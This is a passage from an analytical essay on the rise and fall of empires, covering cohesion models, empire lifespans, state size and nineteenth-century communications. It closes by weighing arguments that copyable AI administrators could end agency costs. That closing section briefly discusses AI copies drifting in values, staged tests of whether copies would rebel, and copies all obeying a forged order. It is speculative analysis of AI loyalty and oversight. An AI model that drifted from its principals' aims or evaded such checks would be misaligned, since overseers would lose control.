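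These equations describe one state that rises and falls once. To get repeated cycles, Turchin simulated many groups on a square grid. *Model 12*, an online tutorial that rebuilds the simulation, starts every group with a cohesion of 0.1. In one generation, cohesion rises to 0.118 in border groups and falls to 0.09 in interior groups. In an empire of 4 by 4 groups, 12 of the 16 are on the border. In an empire of 20 by 20, only 76 of the 400 are on the border, so average cohesion falls.

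In the simulation, a group's fighting power is the size of its empire times the empire's average cohesion, and it falls with the group's distance from the centre. An empire dissolves if its average cohesion falls too low. New empires form on the borders of old ones and replace them. Turchin chose the formulas for the growth and decay of cohesion partly for mathematical convenience.

Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 6*, a course that teaches the same model, reports that when power falls off more slowly with distance, as it would with better roads or faster messages, empires grow larger but become less stable. When power falls off quickly, the grid settles into several medium-sized states that last. In Boulding's model, by contrast, a state that loses less strength over distance gains territory, but the model has no term for what happens inside the larger state afterwards.

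### Too many people and too few posts

Jack Goldstone published a second theory of decline in 1991, which Turchin and others later developed as structural-demographic theory. In this theory, workers, elites and the state all come under pressure when a population outgrows its land.

In an invented example, a country's peasants eat 7 sacks of grain each while land is plentiful. Once land is scarce, they eat 5, the least they can live on. The court and army use 1.5 million sacks a year.

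| Peasants | Harvest (sacks) | Surplus (sacks) | Elite families | Surplus per elite family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 10.0 million | 3.0 million | 20,000 | 150 |
| 1.5 million | 11.5 million | 4.0 million | 25,000 | 160 |
| 2.0 million | 12.0 million | 2.0 million | 40,000 | 50 |

Population growth benefits landowners at first, because labour is cheap and rents are high, and their families multiply. Then the extra peasants eat more than they add to the harvest. By the last row, twice as many elite families are living on a smaller surplus, and the state needs 75 percent of it, compared with 38 percent in the row above. If there are 5,000 official posts, the number of families per post has risen from four to eight. Families without a post have the education, money and followers to lead a revolt, and hungry peasants will join them. The state may also be unable to pay its soldiers.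 Revenue from the Qing land tax, for example, could not keep up with rising prices because the tax was fixed in silver.

Civil war, famine and disease then shrink both the population and the elite, and growth can begin again. In *Secular Cycles*, Turchin and Nefedov (2009) describe century-long population expansions followed by long stagnation, with strong states becoming unstable and losing territory. They also find that prices moved with population. Hoyer et al. (2025) discuss societies that showed the early signs of crisis, including popular revolts, without descending into major violence, but they regard such cases as rare.

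*Repeated Demographic-Structural Crises Propel the Spread of Large-scale Agrarian States* (Bennett 2016) tests whether this mechanism alone could produce something like the history of Europe and Asia. The simulation starts with the few states that existed in 1500 BC and runs for 3,000 years. Elites conquer their neighbours while there is land to take, and turn on each other when opportunities run short. The resulting civil wars account for much of the spread of large farming states. But the simulation fails to produce the Roman, Persian and Tang empires.

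The economist Dan Usher offered a simpler explanation, based on individual choices, in *The Dynastic Cycle and the Stationary State* (1989). People in his model are farmers, bandits or rulers, and society alternates between despotism and anarchy. If a farmer can keep 8 sacks of grain a year and a bandit can steal 6, few people will be bandits. If population growth cuts the farmer's income to 5 sacks, farmers turn to banditry until the two occupations bring in about the same. Each man who leaves farming reduces the harvest that the rulers can tax and adds to what they must spend on suppressing bandits. Eventually the rulers cannot support themselves, and their government collapses. Population falls during the anarchy that follows, farming becomes productive again, and taxing farmers becomes worthwhile again.

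In Usher's model, collapse follows from people comparing incomes, not from declining loyalty, so even a ruler with perfectly honest governors would face it. If the loyalty of AI administrators did not fade from one generation to the next, as some people expect, they might prevent the decay that Ibn Khaldun described, but they would not by themselves create more land or more posts.

### How long empires lasted

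In Ibn Khaldun's theory, a dynasty is more fragile in its third generation than in its first. In the structural-demographic theory, pressure also builds up over a century or more. If such processes brought down most empires, old empires should have been more likely to fall in any given year than young ones. Historians can check this against lists of empires and their dates, without measuring loyalty or population.

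Statisticians often use a formula called the Weibull distribution, in which the share of empires that survive to age t is

exp(−(t/T)^k)

T sets the time scale, and k sets how the risk changes with age. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021), a paper about how long alien civilisations might last, explains that the risk is constant if k is 1 and rises with age if k is greater than 1.

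Suppose T is 300 years. If the risk is constant (k = 1), an empire has a 72 percent chance of surviving the next century whether it is new or 300 years old. If the risk rises with age (k = 2), a new empire has an 89 percent chance and a 300-year-old one only 46 percent. A constant risk counts against an ageing process, because whatever was building up inside the empire should have made it easier to bring down.

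Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that an empire's risk of ending did not change with its age. He used 41 empires, dated between 3000 BC and AD 600, from lists compiled by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. They lasted about 220 years on average. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same pattern in 168 empires from a different database, which lasted 298 years on average. A constant risk produces an exponential distribution of lifespans, in which the standard deviation equals the average and the median is about 69 percent of it. Ciliberti's standard deviation was 310 years and his median 210, both close to these values.

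His formal test did not reject a constant risk either, though he notes that this does not prove the risk is constant. He calculated the average from the same data he was testing, which makes the standard test easier to pass.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied more cases in *The vulnerability of aging states* and reached a different answer. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. Their main database has 324 premodern states, and a second, with 291 political units, gave similar results, according to Resilience. A Washington State University press release on the work contrasts states with people, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. The risk for states did not double in this way, so a few lasted far longer than the rest.

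The press release also quotes one of the researchers, Chi Xu, on the well-known fact that Chinese dynasties of the past two thousand years had an upper limit of about 300 years. This is weaker evidence of ageing than it looks, because chance could explain it. If dynasties faced a constant risk of collapse and lasted 150 years on average, about 13.5 percent would pass 300 years, and the probability that none of ten dynasties did so would be 23 percent.

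Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, reports that from 221 BC to 1911 a Chinese emperor's reign was equally likely to end in any given year, however long it had lasted and regardless of accumulated political or economic tension. Half of the reigns were over within ten years. This is only indirect evidence about dynasties, because a dynasty can survive the loss of an emperor.

Some of the disagreement comes from deciding what counts as one empire. Ciliberti's database counts Rome and Byzantium as a single empire that lasted more than a thousand years, but lists every Chinese dynasty separately. Counting imperial China as one empire would have added another very long lifespan, and dividing Rome by ruling house would have added many short ones. Ibn Khaldun's theory is about ruling houses, so his figure of 120 years is not directly comparable with either average.

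Starting dates can also affect estimates of the risk of collapse. In Ciliberti's data, the average empire is already about two-thirds of its greatest size when its recorded life begins, so the records seem to miss part of its rise. Very short-lived states may be missing altogether, because a kingdom that failed after ten years was less likely to leave a trace. If so, the risk to young states would look lower than it was, and a constant risk could appear to rise at first and then level off, which is the pattern Scheffer and colleagues found.

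A mixture of strong and weak states can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding ageing. If half of all states have a 1 percent risk of ending each year and the other half 0.2 percent, the average risk starts at 0.6 percent. After 200 years most of the weak states have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 0.33 percent, although no state has become safer. If each state also became more fragile with age, the two effects could cancel out, and the overall risk would look roughly constant. Arbesman's result therefore makes strong, universal ageing unlikely, but it is compatible with slower ageing among states that differed a great deal. A sample of only 41 cases could also easily miss a modest trend.

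In *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires* (2024), Rein Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok measured how long empires stayed above half of their greatest size. They found that the largest empires did so for about 180 years. The figure drops to 100 years when they include lesser but still major states. The largest empires became larger over five thousand years, but they did not last longer. States that grew slowly tended to last longer.

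Better administration and communication therefore do not seem to have made empires last longer, even if they helped them grow. This counts against the idea that slow messages and unreliable officials were the main causes of collapse, though rivals presumably benefited from the same improvements. The pattern fits Turchin's simulation, in which a longer reach makes empires larger and less stable.

Ciliberti's data on size support Turchin less well. He measured size roughly, by counting the modern countries an empire covered, and found that empires lasting under three centuries generally grew to their greatest size and stayed there until they suddenly ended. Only longer-lived empires shrank noticeably first. The slow contraction in the worked example above is therefore not typical. A sudden end fits the grid simulation better, because an empire there can dissolve all at once, but it also fits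 foreign invasion, which Ciliberti thinks is a more likely cause.

### Measuring cohesion apart from success

Even clear evidence of ageing would not show that a loss of cohesion was responsible. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and exploitative institutions as possible causes, and their survival data are not enough to distinguish these from a loss of cohesion.

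Cohesion is also hard to observe directly. A historian may cite the early Almohads' conquests as evidence that they had strong asabiyya. If the historian then says that they conquered because they had strong asabiyya, the explanation is circular. By the same reasoning, the historian would infer from later generations' defeats that they had lost their cohesion, so no war could prove the theory wrong.

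Some independent evidence of cohesion survives in army records of desertion, city records of gifts to public buildings, and tax rolls that show who evaded payment. A fair test would check whether cohesion, by these measures, fell before an empire began to lose territory, as it does in Turchin's equations, and whether it fell less in empires that survived. Falling pay or a series of defeats can also make soldiers desert, so the order of events would matter a great deal.

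Turchin can partly answer the charge of circularity. His theory implies that empires should start on frontiers between very different peoples, and frontiers can be located on a map without measuring loyalty. In 2013 he and his colleagues simulated the spread of cooperation under pressure from the horsemen of the Eurasian steppe. According to Bennett, the simulation accounted for up to 65 percent of the variation in where and when large states appeared in Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BC and AD 1500.

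This is better evidence than a story about a single dynasty, but people on the steppe frontier also had horses, frequent military practice and rich neighbours to plunder. Their states might have grown large for those reasons, even without unusual loyalty to one another. *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019), which sets out to replicate the work, notes that the original test compared how often each area belonged to a large state. A model can do well on that test without reproducing the rise or fall of any particular empire.

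Turchin wrote that "the mapping between mechanisms and patterns is many to one", meaning that many different causes can produce the same curve. In *Cycling in the complexity of early societies*, for example, simulated villages fight, merge and break away, and their states repeatedly grow and quickly collapse. These cycles depend largely on how much wealth helps in war and how long a chief can expect to stay in power. Cheon and Poghosyan's version of Turchin's equations, which adds a third quantity for religion, science and art, has a related problem. Changing only a state's starting size, from about a quarter to about two-fifths of the maximum, can make it rise and fall once, do so twice or survive indefinitely. Equations this flexible could match almost any empire's history in hindsight.

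Attempts to explain decline by administration face the same difficulty. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) fits a single curve to fourteen empires and attributes their decline to a burden of administration and coordination that grows exponentially. For Britain, the burden would have to grow by about 7 percent a year, and the overseas Colonial Service did grow by 5 to 7 percent a year between 1900 and 1954. But the service grew fastest after India left the empire in 1947, so the extra officials can hardly explain that loss. For the Qing, the paper compares the burden with state spending, which rose mainly because of rebellions. For Nazi Germany, it compares the burden with the square root of national output.

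They also smoothed out sudden losses of territory, which they considered artefacts of the records. One was the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90 percent of its area between 1820 and 1822, though Brazil did declare independence in 1822. Removing such losses makes a model of gradually growing burden fit the data better than it should. Their equation also makes the burden grow only with time, at the same rate whatever the state's size, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence that larger empires are harder to govern.

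## How state size changed with administrative technology

If the difficulty of governing at a distance kept empires small, states should have grown whenever rulers found better ways to send orders, watch officials or move troops. Rein Taagepera's measurements of the areas of states over five thousand years allow a rough test of this.

### Measuring states on historical maps

Taagepera measured the areas of states on maps in historical atlases and used written histories to fill the gaps. In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), he gave wide margins of error for early states because kings claimed deserts they could not police and their chroniclers described raids as conquests. He put Egypt in 1450 BC at 1 million km², give or take 300,000.

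Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, then reduced all the areas at a given date to one number, the effective number of states:

N = A² / (A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …)

A is the Earth's dry land outside Antarctica, 133 million km², and A₁, A₂ and so on are the areas of individual states. Squaring the areas gives large states more weight. Four equal states would give an N of 4. If they held 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the land, N would be 3.3. If the smallest then broke into ten equal pieces, the world would have 13 states instead of 4, but N would rise only to 3.4. A historian can therefore estimate N for a distant period from the largest states alone.

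On this measure, the effective number of states fell from close to a million before 3000 BC to 24 in 1995. The starting figure is an informed guess, based on Taagepera's assumption that before the first states, each group of about ten people controlled about 100 km². If the groups had a hundred members, which he thought too many, the figure would be about 100,000.

The curve that best fits the data is

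N = 1300 · e^(−0.0019t)

where t is the year AD. N halves about every 365 years along this curve, which gives 29 for 1995, close to the actual 24. For 1925, when the British Empire was near its peak, the curve gives 34 and the actual figure was 9. All the measured values lie within a factor of ten of the curve.

The curve reaches 1, meaning a single world state, around the year 3800. Taagepera also calculated an effective number based on population, which was 15 in 1995. When he required both measures to reach 1 together, the date was about 4000. In a chapter of *More People, Fewer States* (2024), "How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead", Taagepera and Nemčok moved the dates to about 3700 by area and 5000 by population. Elsewhere in the book, they call a single world state highly unlikely much before 3000.

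Taagepera had no theory of why states should merge at a constant rate, so he did not offer the date as a prediction. He also gave a reason the trend might stop. Record-breaking empires often grew by claiming nearly empty land, such as steppe, Australian desert and Canadian tundra. States have now divided up all such land outside Antarctica, so any further growth has to come from other states' land.

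Between about AD 100 and 1995, better technology gave states a larger share of the Earth's surface but not of its people. The effective number by population had already fallen to about 5 around AD 100, and it has never stayed lower. China held about 37 percent of the world's people in 1800 and 21 percent in 1995. The number of people under one government did rise, because the world's population grew. The Han census of AD 2 counted nearly 60 million people, while China had about 1.2 billion in 1995.

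### Why states grew around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600

Taagepera found that the size of the largest states jumped around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. He found no evidence that any state before 3000 BC was larger than about 10,000 km², the area of a large Egyptian district. The unification of Egypt then produced a state of about 250,000 km². He attributes this growth to the specialised occupations that cities had brought, which made it possible to run larger territories.

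The clearest jump in state size came around 600 BC. Until about 650 BC the effective number of states never fell below 8,000, and after 500 BC it never rose above 1,300, even when empires collapsed. Taagepera attributes the change to better ways of governing at a distance, as rulers learned to give governors real power without letting them become independent princes. The Achaemenid Persians did this partly with relay couriers. A few centuries later, China divided authority over each province among three officials who watched one another, and other rulers rotated their governors.

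This is good evidence for the administrative account, because the most lasting jump in size came when rulers got better at controlling their agents. But horses had also changed warfare. Taagepera says in the same article that light cavalry had a crucial effect on the size of Middle Eastern states around 600 BC, and that when it reached China 400 years later, the state of Qin used it to conquer its rivals. Fast riders helped a ruler both send orders sooner and defeat more neighbours, and a state's area alone doesn't show which advantage made it larger.

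Taagepera linked the jump around 1600 to the magnetic compass, which opened the oceans to European ships, and to the telegraph, which came later. He was not sure that this jump was separate from the earlier trend, since the effective number fell no faster between the Mongols and the British than it had between the early Islamic caliphate and the Mongols. Unlike before, many large states existed at once, and the effective number has stayed below 30 since 1800.

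In *More People, Fewer States*, Taagepera and Nemčok explain all three jumps by message speed. They divide history into the ages of "Runner", "Rider" and "Engineer" empires. Of the 98 major empires they list, 20 are Runner empires, 66 are Rider empires and 12 are Engineer empires. The Engineer empires begin in 1800, so the explanation for the latest jump has moved from the compass towards steamships and the telegraph.

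Message speed cannot explain the large differences in state size within the Rider age, when news travelled no faster than a horse or a sailing ship. In the late 1100s the largest state in the world was the Jurchen empire in northern China, with 2.3 million km². By 1309 the Mongols had about 24 million km², ten times as much. Taagepera saw no basic difference in technology and organisation between the Mongols and the Persians of seventeen centuries earlier. At most, couriers set an upper limit on size, and most empires stayed far below it. The evidence that faster messages raised the limit is three events, which Taagepera identified before looking for their causes.

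### Disputed areas

In *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires*, a historian of ancient Persia who blogs as Book and Sword checks some of the areas that other researchers took from Taagepera. The historian objects to a Median empire of 2.8 million km² that supposedly preceded the Persians in Iran. Specialists have doubted since the 1980s that any such empire existed. For Achaemenid Persia, Taagepera took a figure of 5.5 million km² from a 1968 atlas, but adding up the modern countries the empire covered gives 6.9 million.

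Later researchers have proposed large changes to his area estimates for at least eleven empires. According to Book and Sword's *A Correction on Lists of Empires*, most of these changes raise or lower the estimate by about half, but one triples it and another cuts it to a seventh. Researchers often do not say which map they preferred.

Errors of this size cannot explain the long trend. If the largest state's true area were 50 percent greater than recorded, the effective number would fall by a factor of at most 2.25 (the square of 1.5), but it fell by a factor of about 40,000 over the whole period. The errors matter more for the jump around 1600, which depends on much smaller differences. Removing the Medes would make the growth around 600 BC more sudden, because Persia would then have expanded without a large predecessor in Iran.

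### Telegraphs, steamships and railways

The nineteenth century is the closest historical precedent for administration by AI, because governments acquired better means of control within a few decades and left much fuller records than ancient Persia did.

In 1800 a letter from London to India went by sailing ship round the Cape of Good Hope, and a reply could take a year. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered large territories while the directors of the East India Company, who disliked the expense, were still answering his earlier letters. They could recall him but not undo his wars. By 1870 telegraph cables connected London to India, and a message took hours.

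The telegraph cable did not reach the Cape until the end of 1879. In 1878 the colonial secretary, Michael Hicks Beach, wanted the high commissioner at the Cape, Bartle Frere, to avoid a war with the Zulu kingdom. He complained to the prime minister that he could not control Frere without a telegraph and was not sure he could with one. Frere issued an ultimatum that the Zulu king could not accept, and British troops invaded in January 1879.

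Hicks Beach's doubt was reasonable. India already had a telegraph in 1878, when the cabinet told the viceroy, Lord Lytton, to wait before sending a diplomatic mission to Kabul. Lytton sent it anyway. The Afghans turned it back at the frontier, and ministers who had not wanted a confrontation felt unable to accept the humiliation, so Britain invaded Afghanistan. Because of the telegraph, Lytton could not claim that he didn't know what London wanted, but he could still create a situation that London would find hard to back out of.

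Telegraphs also helped local officials coordinate. When Indian soldiers mutinied in May 1857, operators at Delhi telegraphed a warning, and commanders at Lahore disarmed their Indian regiments two days later. News of the mutiny took about six weeks to reach London, and reinforcements from Britain took months more to arrive.

Steam then shortened the journey for troops. General Redvers Buller left Southampton for the Boer War on 14 October 1899 and landed at Cape Town, about 11,000 km away, on 31 October. The voyage took 17 days, about half the time an army would have needed to march the 1,000 km from Beijing to Wuchang. A troop train averaging 20 km an hour would have covered those 1,000 km in about two days. Steam also made it easier to supply troops over long distances. Mules ate the food they carried, while trains and steamships burned coal and carried far more food than their crews ate.

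If these inventions had raised the limit on state size everywhere, large states should have grown generally after about 1850. Taagepera's areas, in millions of km² for the nearest dates he gives, show a more uneven result:

| State | About 1800 | About 1850 | About 1880 | About 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and its empire | 8.0 | 23 | 24.5 | 35.5 |
| Russia, later Soviet Russia | 15.5 | 19.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
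| France and its empire | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 11.5 |
| China | 14.7 | 14.2 | 13.4 | 2.5 |
| Ottoman Empire, later Turkey | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

The 1920 figure for China is a rough estimate for a country that had fragmented.

Britain had acquired about two-thirds of its peak area by 1850, before any telegraph cable connected London to an overseas colony. Russia reached 14 million km² by 1689, about three-fifths of its peak area, using river boats and horses. Spain held 13.7 million km² in 1780, before steamships and railways. Much of this land had few inhabitants, so claiming it took little administration.

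Britain and France later expanded mostly in Africa, helped by steamships, telegraphs, quinine and machine guns. China and the Ottoman Empire also built telegraph lines but lost territory. This is consistent with Boulding's arithmetic, in which an improvement that both sides share moves the border towards the side that is weaker at home. That explanation fits the nineteenth century better than a general rise in the best size for a state does.

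### Why the average state shrank after 1900

In the twentieth century the telephone, radio and aircraft made distant territories even easier to reach, and the overseas empires broke up. France and its colonies covered 10.6 million km² in 1955 and 0.7 million in 1962.

Lake and O'Mahony (2004), in *The Incredible Shrinking State*, measured the average area of independent states, excluding their colonies. It nearly doubled between 1816 and 1876, then shrank over the twentieth century. Using the same data, Cederman, Girardin and colleagues found in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State* (2025) that the average halved during the twentieth century. After the Cold War it had returned to sizes last seen in the early nineteenth century. In Europe, the number of states fell from about sixty in 1816 to about twenty in 1914 as Italy and Germany unified, then rose again as empires collapsed.

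The data leave out colonies, so France counts as a medium-sized European country in 1955, and its retreat from Africa affects the average only by adding new African states. If the data had included colonies, the average would have fallen further.

Taagepera's effective number changed much less. It rose from 9 in 1925 to 19 in 1990 and to 24 after the Soviet Union dissolved, still below the figure of about 30 at the height of the Mongol empire. Six of the fifteen largest states in history existed when he wrote in 1997: Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia. He calculated that the effective number would stay below 30 even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet became independent, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India. Large, continuous countries where most people speak one language have mostly held together, while empires whose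 subjects regarded their rulers as foreign have not.

Lake and O'Mahony tested several explanations for the rise and fall of average state size, including economies of scale in government, openness to trade, differences in what citizens want, and the type of government. None alone explained the whole trend. In an earlier version, Lake and O'Mahony (2002) tentatively attributed the nineteenth-century growth to the increasing number of federal democracies, which tend to be large. A federation such as the United States leaves many decisions to elected state governments that the centre cannot dismiss. If the explanation is right, some of the century's largest states grew by giving up central control over their provinces.

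Trade can explain why better transport might make states smaller. A country with few people has less need for a large home market if it can sell to the whole world, so steamships reduced one advantage of size while also reducing the cost of governing. *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004) argues that borders change partly in response to trade, and in *Trade and Geopolitics* (Li and Zhang, 2016), falling trade costs also cause states to form and dissolve.

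In the first section's invented example, halving the cost of governing raised the limit from ten provinces to twenty. If freer trade also cut each province's yield from 20 units to 12, the ruler would stop at twelve provinces, only two more than before the cost of governing fell.

Nationalism is the explanation with the most detailed evidence. Cederman and his co-authors follow the philosopher Ernest Gellner in defining it as the doctrine that the borders of the state and the nation should coincide. Under this doctrine, when a state rules several peoples, some of them have a reason to leave, however well it governs them, and a people divided between several states has a reason to unite.

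Cederman, Girardin and Müller-Crepon (2023), in *Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size*, tested whether nationalism changes borders by combining maps of state borders since the nineteenth century with maps of where ethnic groups lived. If it does, states containing many groups should lose territory, and states whose dominant group also lives across the border should gain it. They looked for both effects in the state system as a whole, in individual states and in pairs of states, where they could distinguish secession from other kinds of border change. Nationalism both enlarged states and broke them up, but the break-ups had the greater effect. In a book chapter on the subject, Cederman and colleagues add that unification enlarged states in the nineteenth century and that secession has dominated since the twentieth. Irredentism, in which a state claims neighbouring land because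 its own people live there, did not affect average size, as arithmetic would suggest, since a transfer of land between two states changes neither their number nor their total area.

Stable borders may also reduce ethnic division. A state that keeps a territory for centuries can teach its language in every school there, which may be why France is less ethnically divided. Cederman and colleagues note that European states assimilated minorities, and that fear of losing territory led some governments to expel them. Wars also determined when empires fell. The Ottoman and Habsburg empires broke up after losing the First World War, and the Second World War weakened Britain and France before their colonies left. Nationalism explains why the territories did not return to an imperial ruler after such shocks, as Chinese provinces had repeatedly done.

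### How railways and telegraphs helped subjects organise

Technologies that helped governments reach their subjects also made it easier for subjects to reach one another. *The Train Wrecks of Modernization*, by Pengl, Müller-Crepon and colleagues, examines this using data on railway building, ethnic settlement and separatism in Europe between 1816 and 1945. It compares changes in minority regions that gained a railway with changes in regions that had not. Because a government might build lines towards regions it already feared would rebel, the paper also uses a method meant to isolate construction unrelated to unrest.

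On average, railways made separatist mobilisation and secession more likely. The effect was concentrated in less developed countries with weak states and small dominant groups, and in large minority regions. Lines that connected towns within a minority region helped its people organise, while lines that extended the central government's reach made organising harder.

Railways may also have given people more reason to resist. A government might leave a remote province's language and customs alone until railways let it send teachers, conscription officers and tax inspectors there. Cederman and colleagues argue that attempts to integrate mixed populations in this way mostly succeeded in western and northern Europe but often provoked revolt further east. Lower administrative costs led governments to interfere more, which could increase the number of people who wanted to leave.

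The British built railways in India partly to move troops, but the railways also made it practical for politicians from distant provinces to meet. The Indian National Congress, which later led the independence movement, held its first session in Bombay in 1885 with delegates from across the country.

The Ottoman sultan Abdülhamid II extended his telegraph network to watch his provinces, but in July 1908 his own army officers in Macedonia rebelled and used it to demand that he restore the constitution he had suspended thirty years earlier. One of their leaders, Talat, had worked in the post and telegraph office at Salonica. The sultan gave way within weeks, and parliament deposed him in 1909.

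### Loyal governors and lost colonies

Disloyal agents do not seem to have been the main cause of the twentieth-century break-up of empires. If they had been, governors and generals should have led the secessions, but most British governors followed London's instructions through independence. When the white-minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence in 1965, the governor, Humphrey Gibbs, stayed loyal and dismissed the ministers, who ignored him and remained in power.

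In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers because they feared that President Charles de Gaulle would give up Algeria. Conscripts there heard de Gaulle's appeal to the army on transistor radios and refused to follow the plotters, and the revolt collapsed within days. A Roman emperor facing rebellious generals had no way to speak directly to their soldiers. Radio helped de Gaulle defeat the revolt, but France still left Algeria the following year, after more than seven years of war against Algerian nationalists.

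At least for modern empires, this counts against the argument's second premise, that agency costs stopped empires from growing or broke them up. The premise is more plausible for the ancient world, where states grew after rulers learned to control their governors, though cavalry may also have contributed to that growth. Perhaps agency costs limited early empires until better communication reduced those costs, and the resistance of subjects then became the tighter limit.

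The telegraph is an encouraging but incomplete precedent for the third premise, that AI would remove these costs. It nearly abolished delay and made a governor's disobedience much easier to detect. Lytton could still force his government into a war, because ministers who knew exactly what he had done had to decide whether to disown him. An AI administrator with no ambitions of its own would avoid that problem, which faster messages could not solve. But the growth of empires after 1850 depended heavily on which states had the new tools, and most of it was gone within a century as rivals and subjects learned to use them too.

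## The case that AI administrators would end agency costs

A ruler can copy an AI administrator, which was never possible with a perfectly obedient viceroy. If the AI governs one province loyally, the ruler can put copies of it in charge of every other province, and all the copies start with the same aims.

Carl Shulman worked through what this would mean for emulations, hypothetical software models of individual human brains that could do almost any job the original person could, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members would accept deletion for the group's aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he also applied the reasoning to other intelligent software.

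In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that bureaucratic inefficiency and agency problems work against economies of scale in organisations run by people. An AI system could avoid a sizeable share of these problems, he writes, because its parts need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole. It would also have no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe. A reader later quoted the passage in the discussion of Wei Dai's essay *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*.

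Dai's version would reduce agency costs more than Bostrom's. It is also less technically demanding than Dai's earlier idea of separate AIs merging their goals into one, because the copies only need to be trying to do what one particular person wants.

### What copies would save

The governor in the first section lied about the hail because he wanted grain that the ruler also wanted. According to Dai, two people with different values often cannot trust each other to tell the truth. For example, a monopolist would like to charge each customer slightly less than the product is worth to that customer. If he asked them what it was worth, they would all name a low figure, so he sets a single price and loses some sales that would have benefited both sides. If the governor and the treasurer were copies of one AI with the same aim, the treasurer could ask about the harvest and believe the answer,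 and the ruler would not need an inspector.

The ruler would not have to buy loyalty either. In Myerson's model, he has to promise a governor enough to outweigh the rewards of revolt and corruption. If the administrator places no value on a kingdom or a bribe, the ruler need not promise anything, including in the distant province that required a promise of 4,500 sacks. He could therefore hold that province even if nobody trusted him.

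Under Sng's model, this could raise revenue. In the invented example, the collectors' surcharges left the ruler with 250 sacks from the near district and 150 from the distant one. If collectors added no surcharge, he could take 350 from each while the peasants paid the same total as before. A tax office costing 200 sacks a year would then pay for itself in both districts.

AI administrators would need computers, electricity and repairs. But if each new province needs about as much computing as the last, these costs rise only in proportion to the empire's size and create no diseconomy of scale.

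Choosing reliable officials would also cost less per official. Shulman suggests putting copies of a candidate through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while examiners observe the software directly. The Xuanzong emperor could judge An Lushan only by his behavior at court, where An had good reason to seem loyal. An examiner could stage a thousand different chances to rebel and see what the copies did in each. The ruler could infer little about one human governor from the honesty of another, but he would pay for these tests only once, however many copies he then appointed. If the tests cost 100,000 sacks, that is 100 sacks each for a thousand governors and 10 each for ten thousand.

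Copying also multiplies mistakes. A thousand copies of an AI administrator might all obey the same forged order, whereas a thousand human governors have different weaknesses and are unlikely to fail together. The saving in agency costs therefore depends on how reliably the AI agents obey the right person.

A copy that was loyal when the ruler appointed it could still change with experience. Shulman proposes replacing each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state. If this worked, it would also stop the decay that Ibn Khaldun described, because each generation of officials would start in the same state as the first. Shulman thinks some human emulations would agree to be replaced in this way. He compares them to a soldier willing to die for her country, and cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives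 when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical copy elsewhere.

Robin Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, objected that frequently replacing copies throws away what they have learned. Hanson, an economist who had also written about a society of emulations, argued that copies doing different work adapt to it, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. In an empire, one governor might learn how a province's dykes fail and another which clans are feuding, and both would lose this knowledge when the ruler reset them. The ruler could instead let them keep learning, but parts of a large system that adapt to local conditions may also develop different values, and Hanson expects that finding and correcting the differences would take a lot of resources. He notes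 that animals and human organisations share values closely on a small scale, as within one brain or one team, and much less on a large one. He concluded that Shulman had shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's.

Dai accepts part of this for emulations. An organisation that fills its jobs with emulations of the people best at each one ends up with workers who have different values, so it has to trade skill against unity. Dai thinks that copies of an artificial general intelligence could each specialise and "probably" stay aligned with the whole. If so, they would avoid the trade-off, but Dai doesn't explain what would keep a specialist's aims fixed while the rest of it changed.

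### Large plans and specialised services

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised Dai's essay in his newsletter and found the argument compelling for AI that had human-level ability and did what its principal intended. But he doubted that differing aims were the main reason large organisations work badly. At the large companies where he had worked, his aims had not differed from the company's, but its plan was too big and complex for him to understand easily. He thought that explaining a whole plan to everyone might take a great deal of effort even if every agent were perfectly loyal. His objection resembles Garicano's theory, in which an organisation needs levels because nobody can know everything.

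Dai replied with what Hanson calls the "divisions" model. Each division of a merged company runs as if it were still a separate firm, and the chief executive only looks for occasional gains from coordinating them. For example, divisions can sell to each other at efficient prices, whereas separate firms would add a profit margin. Nobody has to understand a larger plan than before, so the merged company can do at least as well as the separate ones.

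Ending agency costs would also make slow communication matter less. A province a month's ride from the capital needs a governor who can decide things alone, but rulers feared that an independent governor with troops might rebel. If AI governors had no wish to rebel, the ruler could delegate almost everything to them and save messages for emergencies.

Shah answered that divisions of one company no longer compete with outside firms, so the company loses a way of finding out which divisions work badly. Dai pointed out that each division can keep its own accounts and the company can close one that loses money. Shah had assumed that each division would be a monopoly with nothing to replace it. He guessed that the loss from weaker competition was small, and by the end of the exchange he was more convinced that agency problems were significantly larger than the other costs. Dai still had some doubt,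 because Hanson had written that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly, and had not answered when Dai asked which other factors he meant. Experiments on teams of AI agents can measure the costs that would remain without agency problems.

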